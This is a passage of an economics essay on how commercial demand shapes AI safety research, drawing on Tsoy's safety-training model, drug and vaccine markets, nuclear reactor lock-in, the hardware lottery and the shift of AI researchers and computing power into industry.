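Tsoy models how profitable safety is for one provider and its competing client firms. In Tsoy's example, the clients are travel agencies that use the provider's language model for customer service. The chatbot cuts their costs, but it may give a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which hurts the agency's reputation. The provider first decides how much safety training to do and bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can then add safety training with its own data before the agencies compete for customers.

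An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/n^β,

where n is the number of examples used for safety training. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, while b sets the size of the extra cost that training can remove and β sets how quickly it falls. If b is 0.4 and β is 0.5, the extra cost with 100 examples is 0.4 ÷ 10 = 0.04. With 400 examples it is 0.4 ÷ 20 = 0.02, and with 1,600 it is 0.01. Each halving takes four times as much data, and an agency stops when more data would cost more than the accidents it prevents.

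This gives the market an incentive to make products safer, and the incentive grows with sales. When the agencies do the last part of the training themselves, a market eight times as large leads them to use four times as much safety data. Accidents then do half as much damage per sale, but with eight times as many sales, the total damage is four times as large. A company can therefore truthfully report that its product has become safer per sale even though total damage has risen.

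Competition adds to the incentive, because an agency that cuts its accident costs can win customers from its rivals. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but part of that gain is a loss to its rivals, so the industry as a whole gains less. For four agencies with moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and the same value of β, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency trains on about 59% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

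However, the same four agencies use about 8% less data than would be best if their customers' gains from cheaper services were also counted. With only two agencies, each would use about 20% more data than each of the four does, because a larger firm has more sales to protect. So competition makes firms spend more than an industry-wide cartel would choose, but adding competitors can reduce what each one spends. None of these benchmarks includes the harm that accidents do to people beyond what it costs the firms.

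The provider's safety training helps every agency, but the provider has to recover the cost by negotiating with each one separately. Suppose extra training would cost the provider 6 and save ten agencies 1 each. If bargaining gives the provider half of each saving, it collects 5 and doesn't do the training, even though the agencies would have paid 6 between them. Subsidies or a minimum safety standard could get the provider to do the training, although a very strict standard might drive it out of the market.

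Tsoy assumes that only the agencies bear the cost of accidents. In an extension where the law shifts part of this cost to the provider, safety spending doesn't change, because the provider passes the cost back through higher fees. Entirely new liability makes each accident more expensive, which encourages safety training, but it also makes the business less profitable, which discourages it. Liability works best when training can prevent most accidents.

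The model covers small, frequent errors that become rarer as training data grows, and it excludes catastrophic risk by design. Firms can learn what small errors cost by paying for them repeatedly, which isn't possible with catastrophes. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so beyond a certain point a larger disaster is no worse for its shareholders.

### Who pays to protect strangers

Suppose one improvement to a chatbot costs $5 per customer and saves each customer $8 in mistakes. The company can charge $6 for it, and both sides gain. Another improvement also costs $5 per customer, but it makes the chatbot harder to use for fraud, which saves $50 for people who have never heard of the company. Customers gain nothing from it, so they have no reason to pay for it. The strangers would pay the $5, but they can't find one another, don't know which of them the fraud would have hit, and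 have no contract with the company.

Externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction, are the strongest theoretical reason to expect commercial demand to neglect some safety research. They can have this effect even when customers are well informed, companies are well run, and nobody is short-sighted or dishonest.

But externalities are common in other research too. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues (2013) that society's return on innovation is about twice the innovator's. By that standard, there is too little of almost every kind of research, including research that makes AI more capable. To show that the market steers AI research away from safety, one must therefore show that safety researchers capture a smaller share of their work's benefit than other AI researchers do. That is very plausible for research on fraud, weapons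 or loss of control, but implausible for research on whether a chatbot gives correct answers.

Laws and publicity can make harm to outsiders hurt the company too. In Tsoy's formula, b includes fines and damage to reputation as well as the direct cost of mistakes, so a heavier fine for harming outsiders raises b and makes safety training more profitable. Some customers also dislike buying from a company that harms others. Some research protects both buyers and outsiders. For example, a better method of getting a model to follow instructions improves the product and makes it less likely to do something dangerous. Neglect should be worst for safety measures that don't also benefit buyers, especially those that make the product slower, more expensive or less likely to do what the customer asks.

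### Evidence from medicine

These are arguments about what companies would do. Medicine has better evidence than AI about how companies actually behave, because medical markets sometimes grow for reasons unrelated to the state of research.

Acemoglu and Linn's *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) used the ageing of the American population to test whether larger markets lead to more new drugs. The number of fifty-year-olds in a given year depends mainly on births fifty years earlier, which no drug company controlled. As large generations aged, the market for the medicines they needed grew, and Acemoglu and Linn compared this growth with the number of new drugs in each category. In a January 2004 draft, a 1% larger market led to about 5% more new drugs, excluding generics (copies of drugs whose patents have expired). Healthcare Economist's *How reimbursement affects innovation* (2017) quotes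 a figure of 6% for all new drugs, and much of that response came from generics. In the published version, Acemoglu and Linn also found a large effect on new molecular entities, which are drugs with a new active ingredient.

This is strong evidence that expected sales have a large effect on the direction of research, but it doesn't show whether that effect is good. A company that develops drugs for a large generation of patients may be serving them well, or it may be neglecting a rarer and more serious disease.

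In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, Finkelstein studied whether American policies that increased the use of existing vaccines also led companies to develop new ones. Healthcare Economist's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Vaccine Policy on R&D* lists among these policies the 1991 recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine and a 1993 decision about vaccine coverage by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Finkelstein found that the policies were associated with a 2.5-fold rise in clinical trials of new vaccines. For several diseases, the extra research was a small waste for society, but in one case its benefits exceeded those of the extra vaccinations the policies had aimed for.

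The working paper, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, found that each extra dollar of annual revenue for a vaccine was associated with 5 to 6 cents of extra investment in developing it, but only in clinical trials, the last stage before sale. It detected no response in earlier laboratory testing or in patent filings. Companies facing a larger market brought existing ideas to completion but apparently did not look harder for new ones. Early research is slow and harder to count, so the study may have missed some of the response. Still, a policy that pays for finished AI safety products might do little for the basic research that later products would need.

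Research that takes a long time to pay off faces a further obstacle, because much of a patent's term can pass before sales begin. Hopenhayn and Squintani mention a study by Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), who used cancer trials to test whether private investment avoids long-term projects. A trial that measures survival finishes quickly when the patients have advanced cancer, because researchers soon learn whether the drug prolongs life. The same kind of trial can take many years for early-stage cancer or prevention. Companies usually file their patents before trials begin, so a twenty-year patent leaves seventeen years of protected sales after a three-year trial but only eight after a twelve-year trial.

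Budish, Roin and Williams found that private research was tilted towards patients whose trials finished sooner. To check whether this was because the science was harder for early-stage disease, they looked at blood cancers, where trials can often finish earlier by using blood measurements in place of survival. The comparison suggests that finding a trustworthy early sign that a treatment works could, without more money, give companies less reason to avoid research that takes a long time to show results. AI safety has a similar difficulty, since nobody can wait for a disaster to find out whether a precaution worked. A trusted early test of dangerous behaviour would make safety work easier to reward, but a misleading one would lead companies to pursue better test scores instead of safety.

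### Funding the right researchers

Companies can also influence research they don't carry out themselves. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, review how other industries did this. Scientists with tobacco industry funding were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Evidence reviews by researchers with soft-drink industry funding were much more likely to report no clear link between sugar and obesity.

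A company can shift a field's apparent conclusions without changing any scientist's views. It can find honest researchers who already favour a convenient explanation, fund them, and leave them alone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection. Suppose fifty scientists study sugar as a cause of obesity and fifty study lack of exercise, and company money lets each exercise researcher train two successors while each sugar researcher trains one. After two generations there are two hundred exercise researchers and fifty sugar researchers. The field now appears to have decided that lack of exercise is the main issue, although nobody has lied or changed their mind.

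Coca-Cola funded extensive research on inactivity and obesity. Tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos, a real cause of lung cancer. Such research can be correct and useful while drawing attention away from the sponsor's product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the same pattern in social media, where Google, Facebook and Twitter supported studies of labels and prompts that discourage users from sharing false posts. Those studies focus on changing users' behaviour rather than the platform's design.

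Their account is more a warning about a mechanism than a measurement of its size. A correlation between funding and findings can't show how much comes from pressure and how much from selection, since people who believe a product is safe may be more willing to take its maker's money. The distinction matters less for the choice of topics, because both lead to more research on the questions that suit the sponsor.

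Unlike cigarette makers, which could not remove the cancer and keep the product, AI companies can often fix a fault that research finds and sell a better model. One would therefore expect them to support research on faults they can repair, and to be less keen on research that might show a product should not be on sale. AI companies also have more control over the evidence than tobacco companies had. Independent doctors could count lung cancers without a cigarette maker's permission, but anyone studying how millions of people use a chatbot, and what happens to them afterwards, usually needs the company's data.

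### From medicine to AI

The drug studies make it hard to believe that sales don't affect AI research. If expected demand can redirect an industry as slow and heavily regulated as pharmaceuticals, it can surely redirect one that releases new models every few months. But the size of the effect doesn't carry over. The 5% response to a 1% change in market size comes from American drug categories, which have clear boundaries, long patents and an official list of new products. AI has none of these, and one general-purpose model serves many markets at once.

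Regulation is a more serious difference. Drug companies must convince a regulator that a product is safe and effective before selling it, while most AI products face no comparable test. The medical studies therefore measure how demand shifts research between diseases when the law already requires companies to pay for safety evidence. They can't show how much safety research the companies would have done if it had been optional.

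Vaccines are the closest parallel to AI safety because both protect people other than the buyer. A vaccinated child is less likely to infect the neighbours, who pay nothing for this protection, so ordinary demand for vaccines is too low. When public bodies recommended or paid for vaccination, they enlarged the market, and more trials followed. Commercial research can therefore serve people other than the buyer when someone pays on their behalf. For AI, that could mean public contracts that require particular safeguards, or prizes for solving a named safety problem. Bryan and colleagues' work suggests that the money must be tied to difficult, valuable projects, since general subsidies attract more companies to the race and can shift research further away from such projects.

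We can learn little from medicine about whether demand can lock in a harmful design, because starting again is much easier there than in engineering reactors, computer chips or large neural networks. A doctor can prescribe a new drug without rebuilding the hospital, and a chemist can start on a different molecule without replacing the tools and training of a whole profession.

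## Two historical cases: nuclear reactors and graphics chips

Nuclear reactors and computer chips are both expensive to redesign, and writers have used each as an example of a technology that settled on one design too soon. Reactors are a closer parallel to AI than typewriters are, because accidents with reactors or AI can harm people who didn't buy the product. Chips are relevant because they are part of the history of AI.

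### How light water won

A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms, and each split releases fast neutrons that can split more atoms. Most reactors need a moderator, which slows the neutrons so that they split atoms more efficiently, and a coolant, which carries away heat to drive a turbine. *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, a series of essays by the physicist Richard Jones, explains that many combinations are possible but only a handful are widely used. Light-water reactors use ordinary water as both moderator and coolant. Heavy-water reactors use water containing a heavier form of hydrogen, which absorbs fewer neutrons, so they can run on natural uranium. Gas-cooled reactors usually have a graphite moderator and use carbon dioxide or helium as the coolant. Molten-salt reactors use liquid fuel, a mixture of nuclear material and hot salt that flows through the reactor.

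Almost all power reactors today use light water. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) attributes the change largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early and developed it heavily for submarines. By the time rival designs were ready to sell, light water was already entrenched.

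A diesel-electric submarine has to surface often to recharge its batteries, while a nuclear one can stay underwater for months. Admiral Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor project, developed one reactor cooled by pressurised light water, which is ordinary water, and another by liquid sodium. The water-cooled one proved more reliable, and the submarine Nautilus went to sea with it in 1955. Light-water reactors suited submarines because their cores could be small. They needed enriched uranium, which contains more of the atoms that split easily, but the Navy had plenty.

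President Eisenhower had committed the country to civilian nuclear power in 1953, and adapting the submarine reactor was the quickest way to deliver it. The Shippingport plant, which opened in 1957, was essentially a naval reactor on land. Jones calls it wholly uneconomic, but it established Westinghouse as a supplier of nuclear power plants.

The American government then helped create customers. It paid part of the cost of early plants, and a 1957 law capped what the industry would owe after an accident. A 1958 agreement offered loans and fuel guarantees to European utilities that bought American reactors. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse began selling complete plants at a fixed price. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) reports that both companies lost heavily on the 14 plants they sold this way. The low prices led other utilities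 to underestimate what a plant would cost, and many ordered one without a fixed price. Utilities had ordered most of the existing plants before anyone had real figures for building and running the first ones. Puffert notes that David was interested in this possibility, that lock-in can happen before people know the payoffs.

General Electric and Westinghouse sold early light-water reactors at a loss. Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a better technology to subsidize it in this way, but the strategy didn't require light water to be better. Both companies had a finished product and could afford the losses, and no rival design had a backer in the same position.

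Cowan's explanation also relies on learning by doing, the idea that each plant makes the next one cheaper or better. The evidence for this is mixed. The Texas Observer (1979) quotes Bupp and Derian, whose study of the industry found that costs rose as companies gained experience. Cost estimates for reactors ordered in the early 1970s were as inaccurate as earlier ones. Operation did improve, but Lyman (2021), in *“Advanced” Isn’t Always Better*, notes that American reactors took three decades to go from producing about 50% of their maximum output to 90%. In the 1960s, the expectation of falling costs probably helped light-water reactors more than any actual fall in costs did.

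### Were the rivals safer?

The online essay *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) claims that light water reactors blocked alternatives that were "both safer and more economical". *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* also argues that path dependence kept engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents.

One argument against light-water reactors is that their compact cores can melt if water stops flowing, even after a shutdown. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel still produces about 6% or 7% of the reactor's full heat at first, or about 200 megawatts in a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat. Fuel melted this way at Three Mile Island in 1979. At Fukushima in 2011, the hot metal around the fuel also reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, which exploded. The small core that suited a submarine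 was therefore a disadvantage on land, where there was room for a larger one.

A gas-cooled reactor can spread its heat through a larger core, and gas cannot boil away. The best evidence that this helps came from China, long after Cowan wrote. *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, by the German nuclear safety organisation GRS, describes tests in which engineers cut the power to the blowers and pumps of a reactor running at 200 megawatts of heat. Control rods stopped the chain reaction, and the remaining heat escaped without active cooling. Dong (2025), in *Testing the feasibility of multi-module HTR NPP*, dates the tests to 23 August and 1 September 2023 and calls them the first confirmation that an inherently safe reactor exists on a commercial scale.

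GRS considers that description too broad, because the tests covered only one kind of accident. Air or water leaking into the core could still damage the graphite, and the plant lacks the pressure-tight containment of a typical light-water reactor. Dong notes that designers usually limit these reactors to about 200 megawatts of heat for safety, so it would take about fifteen of them to match one large light-water reactor.

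The case for molten salt is weaker. Its supporters say the fuel cannot melt down because it is already liquid. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, replies that if cooling stops, the fuel can overheat and destroy the reactor within minutes. These reactors also release radioactive gases in normal operation, which operators must trap and store. Lyman rated molten-salt and sodium-cooled designs as less safe than light-water reactors, and found too little information to rate the gas-cooled ones. Lyman still considers existing light-water reactors far too vulnerable to accidents like Fukushima. But Lyman assessed the alternative designs as they stood in 2021, and nobody knows how safe they would be after sixty years of commercial use.

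All the main types of reactor have had accidents. A list from Idaho National Laboratory includes plants cooled by water, sodium, carbon dioxide and air. When utilities were choosing reactors in the 1960s, the safety advantage of light water's rivals was mostly unproven. Engineers have since demonstrated it for one design in one kind of accident, but far too late for utilities to reverse their choice of light water.

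### Britain and Canada

In 1965 Britain chose one of the alternatives, the British-designed advanced gas-cooled reactor, for its second generation of nuclear power stations. *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023) examines the decision using government archives. The Atomic Energy Authority, which designed Britain's reactors, had helped the state electricity board assess the bids, and the two found the British reactor cheaper than its American rivals. Scientific advisers at the Ministry of Power could not check this because the board refused to give them the figures. The first station, Dungeness B, was due to open in 1970 but was not finished until 1983, at more than twice the planned cost after adjusting for inflation. Britain never exported a reactor of this type.

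The government still decided in January 1978 to order two more stations. According to Hansard (1978), the record of Parliament, it wanted to build on the industry's "extensive experience of gas-cooled technology". Experience could therefore entrench a gas-cooled design too.

This story suggests that Britain should have bought light-water reactors. The economist David Henderson argued this in 1977 and put the loss from not buying them at up to £2.1 billion, but his comparison depended on a price that Britain would probably never have paid. Jones points out that when Britain did build an American-designed light-water plant, Sizewell B, it cost £2 billion in 1987 prices, compared with the £800 million that Henderson's figures implied.

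Britain's safety record is also too short to show whether its advanced gas-cooled reactors are safer than light-water reactors. The fourteen British reactors have run for roughly 550 reactor-years without a meltdown. Light-water power stations have had four major meltdowns, one at Three Mile Island and three at Fukushima, in very roughly 15,000 reactor-years. At that rate, one would expect about 0.15 meltdowns in 550 reactor-years, with about an 86% chance of seeing none.

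Canada had more success with heavy water. It could run its reactors on natural uranium, without an enrichment plant, and it found foreign buyers, including China. A country willing to pay for its own design could therefore stay outside the light-water market. However, heavy water was not clearly safer. In the Canadian design, a loss of cooling water initially speeds up the chain reaction. Heavy-water reactors are also well suited to making plutonium. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in one that Canada had supplied for research.

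### Was this commercial demand?

The Navy was a military customer, not a commercial one. It wanted a small, reliable engine and could pay far more for energy than an electricity company could. Military needs also shaped Britain's alternative, since the first British reactors made plutonium for bombs. In the United States, Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran an experimental molten-salt reactor in the 1960s, but in the 1970s, before there was a molten-salt product to sell, the government withdrew its support and concentrated public funding on a sodium-cooled design.

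Governments also had other motives. *Political Designs*, a history of two French reactors, treats them as products of both national politics and engineering. Allen (1976) concluded in *Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development* that distortion is inevitable when governments use advanced technology for national prestige, and advised against concentrating all development on one project.

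The reactor case suggests that an early buyer with unusual needs can give a design a lead among buyers with different needs. It is poor evidence that commercial demand selects dangerous designs. Commercial pressure came later, when manufacturers sold at a loss to win the market and utilities ordered plants before they knew the real costs. AI could follow a similar course if a design that suits chatbots spreads to hospitals and power grids because engineers know it best.

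### Graphics chips and the 2012 result

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, describes a similar process in computing. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. By 1989 researchers had most of the methods behind deep learning but lacked suitable machines. Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications, which can all be done at the same time. Ordinary processors then worked through instructions one after another and lost time moving numbers to and from memory. In the early 1980s Hinton and others were already arguing that neural networks needed machines that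 could do many calculations at once. Some laboratories built special computers, but most of these were better suited to other kinds of AI, and the promising chips for neural networks were too expensive to keep improving without a consumer market.

Video games provided that market. Drawing a moving scene also requires a huge number of simple calculations at once, and companies had developed graphics chips to do them. In the 2000s researchers began training neural networks on these chips. Hooker notes that in 2012 a group at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. The Toronto network that won the 2012 image contest trained for less than a week on two graphics cards made for gamers.

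That network also needed more than a million labelled photographs, but the chips help to explain why an old idea succeeded when it did. They also complicate the claim that commercial demand narrows research, because gamers with no interest in neural networks paid for the chips that revived an underfunded line of research.

### Chips designed for AI

Once deep learning became profitable, chipmakers began designing for it. Hooker reports that a new generation of chips typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop. The investment paid off only if people used the chips for more than three years, so companies designed them for calculations that successful products already relied on. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, has a component for transformer models called the Transformer Engine.

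This can make an unusual idea look worse than it is. Suppose a new design needs half as many calculations as a transformer, but available chips do them at a fifth of the speed. It will take two and a half times as long to train, and most laboratories will reject it. Hooker's real example is the capsule network, designed to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. In 2019 Barham and Isard found that its operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips specialised for neural networks. This made capsule networks harder to study, but it doesn't prove that they would have succeeded on different chips, which Hooker acknowledges is difficult to establish.

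*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the same concern to current AI, warning that chips optimised for transformers could lead the field to neglect designs that might be better in the long run. It mentions text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it in several rounds. This is a doubtful example, because many text diffusion models are built from transformers and can use the same chips. A design based on very different calculations would be at a greater disadvantage on those chips.

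*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that research also influences hardware. Researchers can develop methods for chips that are not yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to make them. One example is sparsity, which saves work by skipping connections whose value is zero. Early neural network chips could not exploit this well, but by 2020 manufacturers had begun to sell some that could. They had good reason to, since sparsity could make computing cheaper for their existing customers. They would have less reason to invest in a design whose main advantage was that people could supervise it more easily, if such a design exists.

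Hooker also suspected in 2020 that making neural networks ever larger would soon stop producing worthwhile gains. The rapid progress since then is evidence against that prediction and makes the chipmakers' bet look sensible. It is weaker evidence about the alternatives, which have received only a small fraction as much money and effort.

### Two cases chosen for their outcome

Both cases show that a purchase made for unrelated reasons can help determine which technology succeeds. They can't show how often this leads to a bad result, because people chose them after seeing how they ended. For example, five of a hundred technologies that get an early lead from an unusual buyer might keep it despite a better rival. A historian who studies only those five will find an early lead every time, and may conclude that early leads are very dangerous, even though the other 95 did no such harm.

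A fairer test would choose technologies by how they started and then see what happened to them. Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed with public money, would be in that sample. Kelsey found that the British Treasury doubted from the beginning that Concorde could compete with slower aircraft. Years of state support gave supersonic travel a head start, but airlines kept buying the slower planes.

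The history Hooker recounts also includes a lead that didn't last. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules, with programming languages and some machines suited to it. Neural networks still overtook it, but only about three decades after researchers had worked out most of the methods. A safer AI design could also overtake its rivals, but too late to prevent the harm.

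## The move of AI researchers, computing power and papers into companies

A university group built the neural network that won the 2012 image contest and trained it on two graphics cards. Such a group would struggle to repeat that today because companies now employ most AI researchers and own most of the computing power. This matters for all three claims about commercial demand, since a company has far more control over what its own staff study than over what professors study. But industry's measured share of AI research can be about a tenth or almost all of it, depending on what one counts.

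### Who employs the researchers

The best-known figures come from *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, *Science*, 2023), which found that 21% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004 and about 70% in 2020.

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed 42,000 AI researchers through US Census data from 2001 to 2021. They matched researchers' publications to employment records showing where they worked and what they earned. They counted someone as an AI researcher if that person had published more papers in AI, or in a neighbouring subject such as computer vision, than in any other field. By this measure, 48% of AI researchers worked in industry in 2001 and 68% in 2019.

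The 68% and 70% figures measure different things. The PhD figure describes the choices of one year's graduates, while the Census figure covers everybody in the field, including people who chose their jobs decades ago. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, half of them in industry. If 100 new PhDs join the field and 70 of them go to companies, industry's share of the whole field rises only from 50% to 52%.

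Only about a fifth of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004, but nearly half of all AI researchers already worked there in 2001. Many of them must have arrived another way, for example without a doctorate or after some years at a university. The Census study also defines industry as every employer outside higher education, including hospitals, and health care was a common destination for researchers over 45 who left universities. The 68% therefore includes researchers who don't work for companies that sell AI.

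A third estimate is lower. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, collected the online professional profiles of about 150,000 people worldwide who had published at computer science conferences. Among those with PhDs, the share in industry three years after graduating rose from 39% for 2005 graduates to 53% for 2020 graduates. Among the same graduates, the share working for Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft rose from 5% to 11%, a count that excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. The share in tenure-track posts, which can lead to a permanent professorship, fell from 26% to 15%. These figures cover all of computer science, where the pull of industry may be weaker than in AI.

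The number of academic AI researchers roughly tripled even as their share of the field fell. Akcigit and colleagues counted about 3,800 in the early 2000s and about 12,000 around 2020. The number in industry grew faster over the same period, from about 3,500 to 22,500.

Higher pay in industry explains part of the move. The threshold for the top 1% of earners among AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. In academia, it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Over the 2010s, the share of academics under 40 who left for industry each year rose from 4.4% to 6.6%. After the transformer paper was published in 2017, young researchers' moves to large, long-established firms increased by nearly half, while moves to other firms stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues link this to the data and computing power that transformers need, though the timing alone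 can't rule out other causes.

Some academics also take paid work from companies without leaving their universities. The share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside higher education rose from 9.9% in the years up to 2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. The true figure is probably higher, because the records leave out most consulting work.

### Computing power and models

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public capacity also grew, by a factor of 1.8 a year, but private capacity grew faster, by a factor of 2.7 a year. Over five years, those rates would multiply public capacity by about 19 and private capacity by more than 140.

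Within the private sector, a few companies own most of the AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

These figures show little about how the computing power is used. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of the leading models don't own the chips they use. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI*. That is about a tenth of the world total of 17.1 million given in Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Universities can also rent computing power, but the price keeps them from training the largest models.

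Very few universities now produce leading models. Stanford HAI reports that companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6%. Universities made one on their own and five jointly with companies, and other organisations made the remaining two.

Part of that lead comes from the definition of "notable". Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* counts a model as notable if it improves on the best existing results, attracts many citations, has historical significance, gains more than a million monthly users, or costs more than a million dollars to train. Few universities could meet either of the last two criteria, while a company can qualify through spending alone. Even so, a lead of 87 to 1 is too large for the definition alone to explain.

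Ahmed and colleagues found that industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. Nobody can properly update that figure, because the leading companies no longer publish their models' sizes. They also keep most of their methods private. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, and only four with fully open training code.

This divide affects some safety research much more than the rest. A graduate student can study how a small model represents a lie, or prove a theorem about when training fails, without a large budget. But if a dangerous behaviour appears only in the largest models, an outsider can study it only as far as the developer allows. The computing gap therefore gives companies, whether or not they want it, some control over which safety questions other people can answer.

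### Fewer papers, more patents

Companies have a much smaller share of AI papers than of researchers, but estimates of it vary widely.

| Papers counted | Share from industry |
|---|---|
| AI publications of all kinds worldwide, 2024 (Stanford HAI) | 11.5% |
| AI papers in the US Census study, around 2020 (Akcigit and colleagues) | 32% |
| AI papers at computer science conferences with any industry author (Miserocchi and colleagues) | over 45% |

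The first figure includes journals and books from every country, and leaves out papers whose authors' employers are unknown. The last covers only conferences, which are often the most prestigious places to publish in computer science, and it counts a paper by four professors and one Google engineer as having an industry author. People can quote the first figure to argue that universities still do most AI research, or the last to argue that companies dominate it.

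Citation counts don't clearly show whether influential AI research has moved into companies. Stanford HAI found that companies produced 19 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022 but six of the top 100 for 2024. But Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so the count of six must leave out papers that companies wrote with other institutions.

The gap between people and papers exists partly because researchers publish less once they join industry. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018 with academics of similar age in the same field who moved to another academic employer in those years. Comparing them with other movers is fairer because people who change jobs may differ from those who stay. Three years after the move, those in industry were writing 65% fewer papers a year and obtaining 530% more patents than expected from the comparison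 group.

The percentage rise in patents is larger than the percentage fall in papers only because these researchers had so few patents to begin with. Before moving, they averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year. Applied to those averages, the estimates imply a drop to about 0.7 papers and a rise to about 0.4 patents, or roughly four lost papers for each extra patent. Patents therefore replaced only a small part of what they had been publishing.

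The researchers who went into industry were already publishing less than those who moved within academia (2.09 papers a year against 3.39), and some may have left because they were tired of writing papers, so the comparison is imperfect. But the two groups' output had followed similar trends before the move, which makes it more likely that the new job caused much of the fall. The study doesn't show what researchers did instead of publishing. They may have continued the same research in private, under company publication rules, or given up research to work on a product.

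In *Private Sector Is Hoarding AI Researchers* (2025), Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues found that scholars who moved to industry produced less novel work, as Akcigit and colleagues summarise it. Jurowetzki and a partly different group had earlier found, in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), that joining industry raised a researcher's citations only temporarily, according to Miserocchi and colleagues. These results support the idea that companies use talented people for more conventional research. But novelty is a poor guide to safety, because a new way of keeping users online for longer may be more novel than repeating a known test for dangerous behaviour on each new model.

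### What one accepted paper does to a career

People who publish AI papers are more likely to end up at large technology companies. That could be because the companies look for them, or because people who want such jobs choose to work on AI. Miserocchi and colleagues separated the two explanations with a natural experiment.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, publishes every submission, including rejected ones, along with the referees' scores and the editors' decisions. Referees score papers from 1 to 10, with 6 meaning a marginal acceptance. Editors accepted more than 80% of papers with an average above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. Between 5 and 6.5, the decision depended a good deal on which editor handled the paper. In a 2014 test at NeurIPS, another leading conference, second editors rejected 60% of the papers that the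 first had accepted, which suggests that luck plays a large part in these decisions.

The study covered about 18,000 authors who submitted to ICLR for the first time between 2017 and 2020. Accepted authors had written better papers than rejected ones and were more likely to have worked at a top firm already, so a simple comparison of the two groups would mislead. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore looked at authors who were not at one of the six firms in the year before the conference, and gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in scores, age, education and past jobs. The most common score on a paper averaged 6.3 for accepted authors and 4.0 for rejected ones before this weighting, and 6.3 for both afterwards.

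They then compared how the two groups' careers changed, a method called difference-in-differences. If, for example, 10% of accepted authors join a top firm within two years and 6% of similar rejected authors do, they would attribute the 4-point difference to acceptance, because 6% is roughly the rate expected without it.

An acceptance was estimated to raise the chance of working at one of the six firms over the next one to three years by about 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the method. That is a large effect for a single paper, since only a little over 4% of rejected authors made such a move. The effect was largest for students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a PhD), at about 9 points by the third year. Among them, it lasted only for men, while for women an acceptance instead raised the chance of a tenure-track job.

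The study is good evidence that publication affects hiring. Similar people with similar papers had different careers partly because of an editor's decision, so companies must have been responding to the publication itself or to something it brought, such as contact with recruiters at the conference. Students who want these jobs therefore have a reason to work on whatever the leading conferences accept, although the study did not test whether they do.

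### The missing papers

Miserocchi and colleagues also estimated how much public research is lost when researchers join these firms. They compared researchers whose first observed career move was to one of the six firms with those whose first was to a tenure-track post. Five years later, the first group's output had fallen by about 57% relative to the second's, and its AI papers by about 46%. Across everyone who went to the top firms, that amounts to about 1,050 fewer AI papers a year and nearly 2,000 fewer in other areas of computer science.

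The ICLR experiment doesn't support these numbers, though both appear in the same study. An editor's decision is partly luck, but researchers weren't randomly assigned to become professors or join Google. Those who went to top firms had already been publishing more AI papers, and their output had been rising faster. Miserocchi and colleagues point out that this could bias the estimate in either direction. If researchers wrote extra papers to attract a job offer, their output would have fallen anyway and the estimate is too high. If they would have kept publishing more each year, it is too low.

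The estimate may also be too high because new professors are an unusually productive comparison group. They must publish to keep their jobs and often share credit for their students' papers. Universities have a limited number of professorships, so some of the people who joined a top firm would otherwise have gone to a smaller company, where they might have published just as little.

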